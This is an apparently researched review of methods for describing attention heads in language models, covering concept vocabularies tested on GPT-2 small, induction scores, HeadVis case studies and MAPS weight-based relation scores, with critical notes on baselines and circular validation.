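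Wang and colleagues' published averages give a rough idea of how the grammatical labels would have done with the second run's text and statistic. In the name sentences, the name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", a proper noun, and Chouman and colleagues had already accepted "proper noun" as a match for a name mover. The S-inhibition heads put an average of 0.51 on the second "John", the subject of "gave". "Subject" was one of the original dependency labels, and it describes their target better than any of the four routing concepts.

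So grammatical labels might have recovered up to seven of the listed heads under the new conditions, including the two S-inhibition heads that the routing concepts missed. They would still have been poor labels, because they would not distinguish the name movers from the S-inhibition heads. "Mary" and the first "John" are also subjects (of "went"), so "subject" and "proper noun" would fit both groups equally well. The recovery criterion doesn't penalise this overlap, because it only requires each head to pass the cut-off on a suitable concept.

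The evidence against grammatical labels is much stronger for the induction heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 reliably attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, even in sequences of random tokens. These sequences have no sentence structure, so no part-of-speech or dependency label could predict which token that will be.

A better-controlled comparison would change one thing at a time. Chouman and colleagues could have scored the grammatical concepts as shares of attention on the 30 name sentences, or measured the previous-token and self concepts on the original 3,000 samples, but they report neither. Some combinations are impossible, since random tokens have no dependency labels and most Wikipedia sentences have no indirect-object slot like the one in the templates.

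### Concepts taken from the answer key

Circularity would be a problem even if the text and the statistic were held constant, because the two concepts that match roles on the published list, induction target and indirect-object position, come from the literature that defined those roles.

For induction heads, the concept and the definition are almost the same measurement. Wang and colleagues computed an "induction score" on repeated random tokens, which is also the average attention to the induction target, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 scored among the highest. Chouman and colleagues repeat this earlier experiment when they find that these heads attend to the induction target in repeated sequences. Similarly, attention to the indirect object was part of the evidence for calling heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 name movers. Their published average attention of 0.59 is almost twice the cut-off, so a reader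 of the 2022 study could have predicted that they would pass.

Chouman and colleagues changed the vocabulary because the earlier one recovered the 16 heads poorly, then used the same heads to confirm that the change had worked. Nobody knows how the four concepts would have done on documented heads that played no part in choosing them. Chouman and colleagues also do not say how many of the 16 heads an arbitrary vocabulary of the same size would recover by chance.

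Still, earlier studies of the same kind of component are a sensible source of concepts. Repeating a known measurement is also a useful check on software, because a pipeline that failed to find induction heads with an induction score would have a bug. Chouman and colleagues recommend the test mainly to reject a bad vocabulary before spending time on a full run, and it works well for that. A vocabulary that recovers only 3 of 16 known heads, with a given text and statistic, is not ready to label the other 128. However, recovering 13 with concepts designed for those heads does not show that the same concepts will describe the other 128 well.

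The four concepts are narrow. Indirect-object position exists only in one family of sentences, and none of the four would describe a head that tracks quotation marks or one that attends to the last mentioned date.

### Searching for the heads with questions

After adopting the new vocabulary, Chouman and colleagues tested whether the catalogue could find heads in response to a question. The software uses fixed templates to turn each head's record into short documents, 583 in total. It then uses a text-embedding model to rank heads by how close their documents are in meaning to the question. For "which heads copy earlier tokens?", it selected heads 5.5, 6.9 and 5.1.

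The main target was a set of seven heads that Chouman and colleagues call "the canonical IOI L7–9 name-mover heads" of Wang and colleagues (IOI is indirect object identification, and L7–9 means layers 7 to 9). Wang and colleagues reported no such group. They found three name movers, one of which, 10.0, is in layer 10. The circuit table in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists the same three. Even counting backup name movers, layers 7 to 9 contain only four heads of this type: 9.0, 9.6, 9.7 and 9.9.

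If all seven targets belong to the circuit and lie in those layers, at least three must be S-inhibition heads. The set could instead be the three name movers and the four S-inhibition heads, but one of these seven heads is in layer 10. Either way, the set includes both heads that copy a name and heads that steer the copying, and the new vocabulary has no concept for the steering.

Chouman and colleagues report that a search over two fields, the concepts and the relations between heads, retrieved 30 heads, including 5 of the 7 target heads. They give the recall, the fraction of targets found, as 0.411, but 5 of 7 is 0.714. The 0.411 figure is an average over eight phrasings of the question, or about 2.9 target heads per phrasing, so 5 of 7 cannot be the typical result and may come from the best single phrasing.

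The recall of 0.411 has to be judged against a random baseline, and the paper contains more than one. Thirty heads drawn at random from 144 would include 1.5 of the seven targets on average, a recall of 0.21. Chouman and colleagues got about the same recall, 0.20 to 0.22, when they divided the same text about each head into arbitrary groups and searched those instead. A table elsewhere in the paper gives 0.304 for "random" at the same budget of 30 heads. The search's recall is about twice the lower baseline but only 1.35 times the higher one. In the main text, they claim a lift of 1.75, which fits neither ratio but matches the ratio of two results from a different experiment, described below.

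A search over the concept field alone found one of the seven heads among the 30 it returned, slightly fewer than chance would give, while a search over the relations field alone found three. Every value is a whole number of sevenths, so these results probably come from a single phrasing and are not directly comparable with the average of 0.411. In another analysis, removing the concept field from a search over three fields significantly reduced recall, so the field does seem to help when combined with others.

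Chouman and colleagues also tested, without any search, whether the numbers in each field separate the seven heads from randomly drawn ones. The concept field did not separate them in either version of the test ($p = 0.129$ and $0.833$). The field of general statistics did in both ($p = 0.002$ and $0.025$), although the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and did not correct for multiple tests. That field includes copying scores and the damage caused by ablating the head, so unlike the four routing concepts, it contains information about what a head writes and how much it matters.

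### Whether the retrieved heads affect the answer

Finding the right heads by name is a weaker result than finding heads that affect the model's answer. Chouman and colleagues tested for this effect using path patching on 80 pairs of sentences containing names, with an original and a corrupted version in each pair. They patched the activations of a chosen set of heads and measured what fraction of the original logit difference this restored.

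| Number of heads | Retrieved heads | Random heads | The seven listed heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.037 | about 0.05 | 0.117 |
| 15 | 0.088 | about 0.11 | – |
| 20 | 0.182 | about 0.16 | – |
| 30 | 0.409 | 0.233 | – |

Thirty retrieved heads restored 0.41 of the difference, against 0.23 for 30 random heads and 0.12 for the seven listed ones. The 1.75 comes from this comparison, but with 7 or 15 heads the retrieved set did slightly worse than a random one. Chouman and colleagues point out that the set of 30 is more than four times as large as the list of seven, and warn against reading its result as evidence of mechanistic precision.

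The random baselines are also inconsistent here. In a related experiment, Chouman and colleagues patched all 12 heads of a layer at once and found the largest effects in layers 7, 8 and 9 (16.9%, 22.3% and 29.4%). Random sets of 12 heads restored between −0.3% and 1.6%. In the table above, random sets of 7 and 15 heads restored about 5% and 11%, so one would expect random sets of 12 to fall between those values. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

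They then tested whether the heads retrieved by any one field had more causal effect than random heads. After a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter to allow for the number of comparisons, the p-value was 1.0 for every field, including the concepts. They suggest that the circuit is too spread out for any small set of heads to restore much of the behaviour, and that their attention measurements are related to, but not the same as, causal effects. The low score of the seven listed heads is consistent with the first explanation. The test could also have been too weak to detect a modest effect.

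### What the pre-registration covers

Chouman and colleagues state that they pre-registered all five of their GPT-2 experiments. Before computing the outcomes, they wrote down their predictions and stored a SHA-256 hash of each, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. The hashes are in a folder of the project's own output, so outsiders could confirm the timing only if someone had also published or time-stamped them elsewhere, which the paper does not mention.

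The five experiments compare retrieved heads with random sets of the same size. Four use ablation:

- Removing 3 retrieved heads increased the loss on repeated sequences 3.14 times as much as removing 3 random heads.
- The same number of heads had 2.00 times the effect of random ones on copying accuracy.
- Removing 10 heads had 4.49 times the effect of random ones on attention to the indirect object.
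- Removing 50 heads had 4.11 times the effect of random ones on the prediction of common word pairs.

The fifth is the path-patching comparison with 30 heads. Each figure for the random sets is the mean of only three draws. Chouman and colleagues also chose the number of heads for each experiment from a sweep on the same data, which could favour the retrieved sets.

The change of vocabulary happened during the pilot, before the five pre-registered experiments, and neither the 3 nor the 13 is claimed as a prediction. None of the five experiments repeats the search with grammatical concepts, so their results cannot show that routing concepts work better. They do offer some support for the catalogue as a whole, because removing three heads chosen by a search for induction harms copying more than removing three random heads. That result doesn't depend on anyone's list of reference heads.

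### Their advice for other components

Chouman and colleagues conclude from the GPT-2 pilot that the concepts for a type of component should come from the outputs it produces, not from surface features of the inputs that activate it. They then apply this general rule to several types of component.

| Component | Recommended concepts | Evidence in the same study |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Shares of attention on types of position | The change from 3 to 13 reference heads |
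| Filters in image networks | How selectively a filter responds to each class of image | An image-classifier experiment, with no competing vocabulary |
| Learned features and linear projections | Weights that rebuild the component from a fixed set of directions | None |
| Components that mainly sort tokens by surface form | Parts of speech and dependency labels | None |

They still consider grammatical labels suitable when a component mainly distinguishes categories of surface form, and they describe the original 48 concepts as well suited to analysing how feed-forward layers represent tokens. This is plausible, since an MLP neuron works at one position and could well respond to a category such as plural nouns, but they did not test any language-model neurons.

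The rule also fits the advice for image filters poorly. Class selectivity is calculated from how strongly a filter responds to pictures of dogs, cars and so on, so it describes what activates the filter rather than how the filter affects the network's answer. If the rule meant "describe outputs" in the ordinary sense, the advice would be to measure how the class scores change when the filter is made stronger or weaker.

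For frontier models, Chouman and colleagues expect learned features computed from the model's own residual stream to be the natural vocabulary. They also suggest that such features would capture the three heads they missed. They tested neither idea, since they analysed the components of only one language model, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), and did not fill the concept field with learned features for any model.

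*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* labels heads in the same model, which allows a small check. It labels head 5.5 an "induction head" and 9.9 a copying head, usually for names, with some induction. Both labels agree with the documented roles. It lists head 7.9, one of the four S-inhibition heads, under phrases of reasoning and justification such as "just because" and "of which". That may well describe what the head does in ordinary text, but a recovery test based on name sentences would count it as a miss. Learned features would therefore not automatically solve the problem with the S-inhibition heads, although one head is too few to show how often it would arise.

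### Which contrast the result bears on

The two vocabularies that Chouman and colleagues compare describe attention weights, not the vector that a head writes. Their comparison therefore can't show whether descriptions should be based on what a head reads or what it writes, although they present the result as a lesson about inputs and outputs.

Attention-routing labels leave out whether a head raises or lowers the score of the name it attends to. Head 9.9, a name mover, and head 10.7, a negative name mover, both attend to the names, so "attends to the indirect object" could fit either one, but 9.9 raises the name's score and 10.7 lowers it. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) separates them by using each head's parameters to infer what it would write. It classifies all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them.

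The result also provides little evidence about position versus content, even though routing labels sound positional. Previous token and self are purely positional, but neither is the documented role of any of the 13 heads with published numbers. The other two concepts, induction target and indirect object, depend on content. A head can find an induction target only by matching the current token with an earlier copy. The indirect object comes first in some of Wang and colleagues' templates and second in others, so a head can't locate it with a fixed offset and has to use information about which name occurs twice.

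The result still gives some support to the distinction between surface and functional descriptions. When the name movers attend to "Mary", it is grammatically a subject of "went", and it becomes an indirect object only if the model completes the sentence that way. A dependency label on the existing text cannot express that possible role or an induction target. The evidence is strongest for the induction heads and weaker for the name movers, because the label "proper noun" might have recovered them with a different statistic.

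This contrast is also confounded, because each of the 48 original concepts describes a token on its own, while a routing concept relates the token to the position where the head is working. Grammatical concepts can be relational too. Clark and colleagues scored BERT's heads by whether they attended from a verb to that verb's own object, which is a much more demanding test than whether a head attends to objects in general. Chouman and colleagues did not try grammatical concepts of this kind, so part of the gap between 3 and 13 may come from describing tokens one at a time.

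## Describing where a head looks

A routing primitive is a rule about pairs of positions. For a position where the head is working and a position it could read from, the rule either picks out the pair or it doesn't. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) represents one such rule as a matrix of ones and zeros laid over the head's attention weights. If $t_{ij}$ is 1 for the pairs that the rule picks out and 0 for the rest, the score is the share of the head's attention that falls on those pairs:

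$$s = \frac{\sum_{i,j} t_{ij}\,A_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}}$$

For "previous token", $t_{ij}$ is 1 only when $j = i - 1$. The *transformer_lens.head_detector* module in TransformerLens, a software library for studying transformers, calculates this share by default and has built-in rules for previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. Users can also supply their own matrix, so any pattern they can write down in advance can become a primitive.

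### The induction score

Researchers usually compute the induction score on a random sequence of $n$ tokens followed by an exact copy. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give the formula, under the name "prefix-matching score":

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\;i-(n-1)}$$

For each token in the second copy, the formula takes the attention on whatever followed that token the first time, then averages. Take the four tokens "fig lamp nine rope", repeated once, and a head with these invented weights:

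| Position | Token | Induction target | Attention on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | fig | lamp (position 2) | 0.8 |
| 6 | lamp | nine (position 3) | 0.7 |
| 7 | nine | rope (position 4) | 0.5 |
| 8 | rope | fig (position 5) | 0.2 |

The weights sum to 2.2, so the score is 2.2/4 = 0.55. The general share defined above also counts the attention of the first four tokens, which have no target, and gives 2.2/8 = 0.275. With a cut-off of 0.30, like the one used for the GPT-2 heads, the head would pass on the first score and fail on the second.

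The score also depends on the length of the sequence. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens scores 0.16 on this short example but only 0.014 when $n$ is 50, the length that Aoyama and colleagues normally use. When $n = 2$, the induction target is the previous token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses random tokens so that a head cannot score well just by attending to words that would plausibly come next. Its definition of an induction head also requires the head to raise the model's score for the token it attends to, which the induction score does not measure.

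In a replication published with that study, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how much of a head's effect such rules explain. He took two-layer transformers without MLP layers, replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version, and compared the change in loss with the change from ablating the head. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference in loss that ablation made. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. So "previous token" almost fully describes where the first head looks, but the induction rule leaves about a quarter of the second head's effect unexplained, even in a very small model.

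*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads that copy whole concepts. These heads attend to the last token of a multi-token concept, whereas ordinary induction heads attend to the next token to be copied, so the paper scores the two kinds separately. It also multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, so that large weights that contribute almost nothing count for less.

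Tests on random tokens can also miss a head's behaviour. In the discussion of *some common confusion about induction heads*, a contributor reports heads in GPT-2 small that depend on distant context but have low induction scores. The test replaced the distant text in a head's input with unrelated text and measured how much worse the model then used its context.

### A head that matches rhymes

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for studying attention heads in ordinary text, with four case studies from Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. Users choose a head by its scores, read the passages where it attends most strongly, then examine individual pairs of tokens. The tool computes the induction score on a standard text collection rather than on random tokens. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) extends the tool to more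 than 36,000 heads in 37 models, which users can rank by precomputed scores.

Ranking by induction score works well for heads that copy literally, which Luger and colleagues often found in early layers. The induction heads in the middle layers were less literal. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not appeared before, so this pair adds nothing to the induction score.

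To find out what the head was matching, Luger and colleagues used QK attribution, a method that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had described. The residual stream at each position is approximately a sum of learned features, $x_i \approx \sum_m a_{im} f_m$, where $f_m$ is the direction of feature $m$ and $a_{im}$ is how active it is. The raw attention score then breaks up into one term for each pair of features:

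$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j \;\approx\; \sum_{m,n} a_{im}\,a_{jn}\; f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, f_n$$

The full version also has terms for biases and for what the features don't capture. The largest terms show which feature at the working position responds to which feature at the source. In a literal induction head, the feature "current token is X" would pair with "token after X". In the poetry head, a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line pairs with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV side is the same as in literal induction, since the head reads a line break and raises its score.

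The primitive "induction target" would cover this head's literal matches but not its rhymes. "Line break" would correctly describe where the head attends in the poem, but not why it attends to the break after "dream" rather than the others. A better description keeps the induction rule, "attend to what followed an earlier match", and uses learned features to define a match. Luger and colleagues support their account with attention patterns and with attributions for one pair of tokens, but they report no intervention on this head.

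A list fixed in advance could hardly include every kind of match. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms, and the first items of two lists. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report features for induction on surnames, direction words, and syllables within words that begin with C or K.

Even literal induction can have more than one cause. Kamath and colleagues gave the model a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ended in "Aunt Mary", and it continued with "Sue". The attention to "Sue" came partly from "Mary" matching "token after 'Mary'", and partly from features for the names of aunts and uncles matching each other. An induction score would measure this attention but not distinguish its causes.

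### A head with three unrelated behaviours

Earlier research had found that an early-layer head in the same model helps work out the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues examined the head in ordinary text and found two other behaviours. The model's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also often attends between the pieces of a long word, such as from "ability" back to "interpret".

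A previous-token score would partly capture the behaviour on years and split words, because in these examples the target is one position back. But the score averages over every position, and most tokens are not the second half of a year or a word, so it could easily be low. Even if it were high, the label "previous-token head" would leave out the condition that the current token is the second half of a year or a word. Describing the behaviour on line breaks requires a different primitive, "previous line break", because the target can be many tokens away. Parts of speech would not describe any of the three behaviours.

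Luger and colleagues first sorted the examples by which tokens attended to which. They then ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, on the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs. In all three, the years, words and line breaks formed separate clusters. They treat this as a source of hypotheses, not as proof, because a visible difference between activations may have no effect on the attention score. They have not done a more direct test, which would be to build three heads, each with one of the behaviours, and show that together they reproduce the original.

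The description of the years was also slightly wrong. Attributions paired a feature for the token "1" with features for particular three-digit endings, which seemed to fit every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues then tried the different years in a fixed prompt and found strong attention only from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown this limit, and the researchers do not explain it.

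Only 13 years are missing, 1987 to 1999, but they are presumably much more common in modern text than most years in the range. Someone writing a label from a handful of examples would almost certainly have written "years from 1000 to 1999". The sweep used a single prompt, so the exact boundary might differ with other prompts.

### The answer-selection head

Kamath and colleagues earlier studied how the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. A small group of heads attended to the right option because a "correct answer" feature was active on its tokens. To check this, they weakened the feature on the right option, strengthened it on a wrong one, and observed how the model's answer changed. They warned that their names for heads describe the heads' roles on the prompt studied, and that they don't expect heads to play only those roles on other prompts.

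Luger and colleagues looked at the passages where one of these heads, the "answer selection" head, was most active. None of the top examples was a multiple-choice question. Principal component analysis didn't help either, because the activations formed one continuous cloud.

The attributions were more informative. The head seemed to work similarly in a multiple-choice question, a function for classifying sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. It responded to features at the source position for content that the model had marked as relevant, and to features at the working position for being about to produce the matching content. The OV circuit then copied the content.

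The features were different in each example, so the head could be doing many separate but similar things. To check, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up close to it. They found other features for relevant content, so the head treats these features as similar even though they were nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream. When they repeated the analysis with a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

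None of the usual routing rules would describe this head, because its targets have no fixed offset and needn't repeat an earlier token. A primitive designed for the task, such as "share of attention on the correct option", would probably give the head a high score on multiple-choice prompts, but the label would be misleading because such questions are only a small part of what the head does. "Attends to content marked as relevant" fits the examples better, but it is so broad that it could describe many different behaviors.

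Luger and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their best guess is that the head has a single function, but they have looked at only a handful of examples and say they lack a hypothesis precise enough to validate. They can only observe that every example so far fits the same loose template. With a precise text description, they could test every example in the dataset and notice the ones that don't fit.

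### The city that does not belong

The tokens most involved in the fourth head's attention are place names, with some names of people and teams. Grammatical labels would describe these tokens well, because nearly all are proper nouns, but the head doesn't attend to proper nouns in general. From "Madrid", it attends to "Messi" and not to "Modrić", although Modrić is the one who played for Real Madrid.

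Luger and colleagues tested the apparent rule on 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", with four cities from the country and one from abroad. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any other city, compared with 20% expected by chance. "Proper noun", "city" and "subject of the sentence" apply equally to all five cities, so none of these labels could predict which city would get the most attention. The description has to include a relation, such as "does not belong to the same set as the current word". Luger and colleagues call the behaviour same-set suppression.

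They also found the rule in the weights. After subtracting averages, they compared each country's query vector with the key vectors of cities using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The mean similarity was −0.47 for a country's own cities and +0.01 for other cities. A country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17 in the residual stream before the head's matrices act on it, so the head reverses the sign.

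The head's behavior was less clear on ordinary text. Some of its strongest examples don't involve places, and others show attention among places in the same region with no odd one out. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, 0.87 of the head's attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", went to the word "a". Attributions showed that a feature for Zambia was active at "a". An earlier head had put it there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. Any vocabulary restricted to visible tokens would miss this, because "a" has no visible connection with Zambia.

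When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell to 0.08, as the rule predicts. With 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27. This is well above 0.08 but less than a third of the original value, so the mismatch between countries explains only part of the attention from "Ivory". Luger and colleagues describe the mechanism as one part of what the head does with places.

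QK attribution has a further limit that affects all such descriptions. It explains the raw score for one pair of positions, but because of the softmax, the attention a position receives also depends on the scores of the other positions. A head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. Luger and colleagues note that they would not see this by studying one pair at a time.

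### Categories drawn from the attention patterns

Researchers can let a program group attention patterns instead of choosing routing rules in advance. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated each head's attention matrix as a picture of 256 by 256 tokens. They trained a vision model to fill in hidden parts of these pictures, then used its internal summary of each picture to sort the patterns into clusters. The matrices came from three sizes of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, while the models completed Java programs.

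Some clusters showed familiar patterns, such as diagonals resembling those of induction heads and vertical stripes where many positions attend to one token. Others contained square structures that Katzy and colleagues had not seen documented. The squares did not appear on random tokens, so testing a vocabulary only on random sequences would not show that it needs a term for them. Katzy and colleagues conclude that the field needs a more detailed taxonomy of attention patterns.

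The clusters cannot yet serve as a vocabulary, because similar squares at different scales ended up in different clusters. The program also clustered each head separately, so cluster numbers do not correspond across heads. The pictures contain no information about the tokens, so the method could not determine what a head was matching. For example, an induction head that matches rhymes and one that matches identical words could both produce diagonal fragments.

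The patterns contain some information about whether the model's completion is correct. A classifier given only each head's cluster predicted this with 55% to 70% accuracy, depending on the task. Guessing would give about 50%, since half of the samples were correct. Katzy and colleagues say that their method identifies patterns but does not explain the mechanisms behind them.

### One label for a head with several roles

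Many heads produced more than one cluster of patterns, as one would expect if heads are often polysemantic, meaning that they have several roles. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic.

Labelling each head with its highest-scoring concept works badly for heads with several behaviours. The line-width head's label would depend on the text used. A history book could make it a "year head", and a file with short lines could make it a "line-break head". Either label would correctly describe part of what the head does, but would not show that it does anything else. Keeping the full list of scores helps only if the vocabulary contains all three concepts. Even then, averaging over a whole text can make three precise behaviours look like three weak associations.

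The number of roles a head has also depends on how broad the concepts are. The answer-selection head has at least three roles if the vocabulary has separate entries for correct answers, sentiment labels and speakers, but only one if a single entry, "content marked as relevant", covers them all. An estimate such as 90% therefore depends partly on which behaviours the researchers count as unrelated.

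In neurons, polysemanticity is associated with superposition, in which a model stores features as overlapping directions. A neuron has only one output vector, so if it responded to both years and line breaks, later layers would need the outputs of other neurons to tell the two apart.

Luger and colleagues point out that an attention head does not have this limitation. Its OV matrix can send different source vectors in many different directions. The line-width head could write information about years in one direction and about line width in another, and later components could read each from this head alone. The head would then be polysemantic without superposition, and a list of several labels, each with its own condition, could describe it completely. Luger and colleagues have not established whether this is true of the line-width head.

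If a behaviour is spread over several heads, labels for a single head cannot fully describe it. Jermyn and colleagues found indirect evidence that this spreading occurs in an 18-layer transformer. They trained a replacement for an attention layer, allowing each feature in the replacement to draw on any combination of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They present these results as preliminary. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some behaviours are spread across heads, but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model.

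In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use pieces of weight matrices, rather than heads, as the unit of analysis. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, and trained the split so that as few pieces as possible matter for any given input. In the attention layers, they report specialised pieces that span several heads. For behaviours like these, a routing primitive would have to measure the attention of a piece, because scoring each head would divide one behaviour among several labels.

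## Describing what a head writes

A vocabulary has to describe a head's OV circuit to show whether the head raises or lowers the score of a name it attends to. A label for where the head attends does not include this information. Researchers have tried describing the OV circuit with pairs of tokens (one the head reads and one it promotes), with single output tokens, and with learned features.

### Pairs of tokens

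Elhelo and Geva presented a method called MAPS at the ACL conference in 2025, in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. MAPS describes heads from their weights, without running the model on any text. Suppose a head puts all its attention on the token "France". If $e_s$ is the embedding of that token (the vector that represents it at the model's input) and $W_{VO}$ is the head's OV matrix, the head adds $e_s W_{VO}$ to the stream. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding $U$ gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

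$$m_s = e_s\,W_{VO}\,U$$

The highest scores belong to the tokens that the head promotes when it reads "France". Stacking these rows for all tokens gives the matrix

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

where the rows of $E$ are the embeddings. (MAPS treats vectors as rows, so $W_{VO}$ is the transpose of the matrix $W_O W_V$ used earlier.) GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so $M$ has about 2.5 billion entries for each head.

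The formula ignores bias terms, and it uses the embedding, whereas a real head reads a residual stream that earlier layers have changed. To partly account for those changes, Elhelo and Geva pass the embeddings through the model's first MLP layer before applying the head's matrix. They skipped this step only for Llama-3.1 70B, because the results were better without it.

A concept in MAPS is a relation, which is a list of token pairs such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). The relation score of a head is the fraction of pairs in which the second token is among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens in the row of the first:

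$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[t \in \mathrm{top}_k(m_s)\right]$$

Here $D_R$ is the list of pairs for relation $R$. For GPT-2, the country-to-capital list has 43 pairs in which both words are single tokens, and $k$ is 10. A head's score is the fraction of the 43 countries whose capital is among the top ten entries in the country's row of $M$. The best head in GPT-2 xl, a larger version of GPT-2 small, scores 0.98 (42 of 43).

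Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. For capitals in GPT-2, this requires the head to succeed on only seven of 43 countries. That threshold is still far above random guessing, because a random token has about a one in 5,000 chance of being in the top ten.

For copying, only the highest-scoring token counts, except in the Llama-3.1 models. Their vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens, with several for many words, so the cut-offs are the top 3 for copying and the top 25 for everything else. To find heads that suppress a relation, Elhelo and Geva reverse the signs of the scores and count in the same way.

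They wrote lists for 20 relations and scored every head in six models. The relations cover general knowledge, grammar and word relations, translation, and simple operations such as "word to first letter". In GPT-2 xl, 60 of the 1,200 heads pass the test for capitals and 71 pass the test for copying names. In Llama-3.1 8B, only 5 heads pass the test for capitals. No heads pass the test for homophones, such as "sea" and "see", in five of the models, and two pass it in the sixth.

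The same procedure can search a model for antonym heads, which would promote "hate" on reading "love". Between 11 and 15 heads pass in each of five models, and 5 pass in Llama-3.1 8B. The best head, in Pythia 6.9B, gets 64% of its pairs right. No head in GPT-2 xl gets more than 38%, so "antonym head" is a much looser description there than "capital head".

### Comparing the scores with a running model

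A score computed from a head's weights predicts what the head will do when it reads a word. To test these predictions, Elhelo and Geva gave the models short prompts such as "This is a document about England", multiplied each head's actual output by the unembedding, and checked whether "London" was in the top $k$. They then correlated the scores from these outputs with the scores from the weights across all the heads in a model. They ran the test both with each head forced to attend only to the source word and with its attention unchanged.

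| Relation | Model | Attention forced onto the word | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | Pythia 12B | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Word to antonym | GPT-2 xl | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Copying | Pythia 6.9B | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Product by company | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Word to last letter | Pythia 12B | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Suppressing homophones | GPT-2 xl | 0.10 | 0.04 |

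Most correlations are high when the head has to attend to the word. This mainly shows that the embedding is a good substitute for the real residual stream, since the same weights produce both scores. The second column is a better test of behaviour, and the correlations for some relations are much lower there. Some of the weakest results are for relations that hardly any head implements. For example, the best homophone suppressor in GPT-2 xl scores 0.01, so there is almost nothing to correlate.

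Country names of several tokens can't appear in $M$, so Elhelo and Geva also ran the test on multi-token words for 11 relations in three models. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was no more than 0.05 below the single-token result, and the largest drop was 0.13.

They then removed heads to test whether the model depends on them. For each of 13 relations, not including antonyms, they ranked the heads by relation score, set the outputs of the highest-ranked ones to zero at the last position of the prompt, and measured accuracy on a task that requires the relation.

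| Model and task | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, capitals | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, capitals | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 6.9B, comparatives | 124 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, nouns to pronouns | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

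The capitals result in Pythia 12B is striking, especially since accuracy on two control tasks stayed at about 0.9. But the experiment removed 75 heads, and only 31 heads in that model pass the 15% threshold for capitals. The result shows that the high-scoring heads matter as a group, but it can't show that 15% is the right threshold or that each of the 31 heads is labeled correctly.

The last two rows show that a label read from a head's weights does not establish that the model needs that head for the task. In Llama-3.1 70B, 12 heads are classified as "noun to pronoun", but removing 154 heads in order of their score does not affect performance on the pronoun task. Those 12 heads may well promote "she" when the input is "actress", but the model can evidently produce the pronoun without them, perhaps through MLP layers or other heads that compensate.

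### A control for similar words

With such a low threshold, a head might pass only because related words have similar embeddings. To check for this, Elhelo and Geva replaced every OV matrix with random numbers with the same average and spread as the real matrices in that layer. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of the 1,200 random matrices passed for some relation, compared with 250 of the real heads. No random matrices passed in the other five models.

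Comparing a head with random matrices rules out pure chance but doesn't really address similarity. A random matrix sends "France" in an arbitrary direction, so it no longer matters that "France" and "Paris" started out close together. But a trained head that leaves the direction of its input roughly intact would promote many words close to the one it reads. Given "France", such a head could rank "Paris", "French" and "Germany" near the top, and so appear to compute capitals and languages without computing either.

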